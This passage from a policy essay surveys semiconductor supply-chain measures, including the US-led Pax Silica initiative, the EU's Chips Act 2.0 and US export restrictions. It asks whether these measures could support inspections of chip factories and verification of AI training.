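| Foundry | The United States and Japan subsidise factories. India is developing a chip industry. |
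| Packaging | The United States is attracting plants to Arizona. The EU wants to correct its past neglect of this stage. |
| Memory | The United States restricts HBM sales to China, where companies are trying to make their own. |
| Equipment | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports to China, which is developing its own machines. |

Most of these governments want more suppliers, but only in countries they trust. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, says the initiative aims to reduce dependence on vulnerable supply chains and increase "trusted production capacity" and investment. The EU joined in June 2026 for similar reasons, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).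 Neither source mentions inspecting chip factories or verifying AI training.

Pax Silica could still be a useful place to agree on inspections. Its members include the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are home to the three HBM makers and ASML, and Taiwan supports it. But inspectors can't necessarily check a trusted supplier. In The Statesman's *Pax Silica, a slap on China’s face?*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw refers to ten semiconductor plants at various stages of development and calls India a "trusted country", by which he means that it delivers reliably.

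The EU's main proposal is Chips Act 2.0, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026. The Parliament and member states still have to approve it. The 2023 Chips Act aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. The European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts the share below 10 per cent and says the 2023 law paid too much attention to large factories and too little to advanced design, packaging, materials and demand. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) reports that a companion bill, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years and would set sovereignty requirements for cloud providers in sensitive sectors.

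These plans partly conflict. *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) cites Centre for European Policy Studies estimates that each of the EU's 19 planned AI Factories needs up to 25,000 advanced chips and each of up to five larger "gigafactories" needs at least 100,000. Together they could need about a million chips, nearly all expected to come from Nvidia. The EU would then have more data centres at home but depend even more on one American designer. Buying some chips from other designers would reduce that dependence.

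Chips Act 2.0 would also produce information that inspectors could use. According to Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*, companies bidding for contracts for critical systems would have to describe their supply chains and their plans for dual sourcing. The Commission could demand information from chip companies even outside a crisis. The purpose is to prevent shortages like the one in 2025, when Chinese export controls interrupted deliveries from the chipmaker Nexperia. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) does not list AI oversight among the problems the law is meant to solve. But the EU already has a compute threshold in its AI Act, so it would have good reason to collect chip counts under the new law.

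US policy comes closest to combining supply with oversight. The rule on rented chips and the proposed Chip Security Act would help officials learn where chips are and who uses them, but they are meant to keep computing power from China and would not verify what American developers train. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment much as Barnett recommends, though because of national rivalry. It includes no offer to sell equipment to a Chinese factory that admits inspectors.
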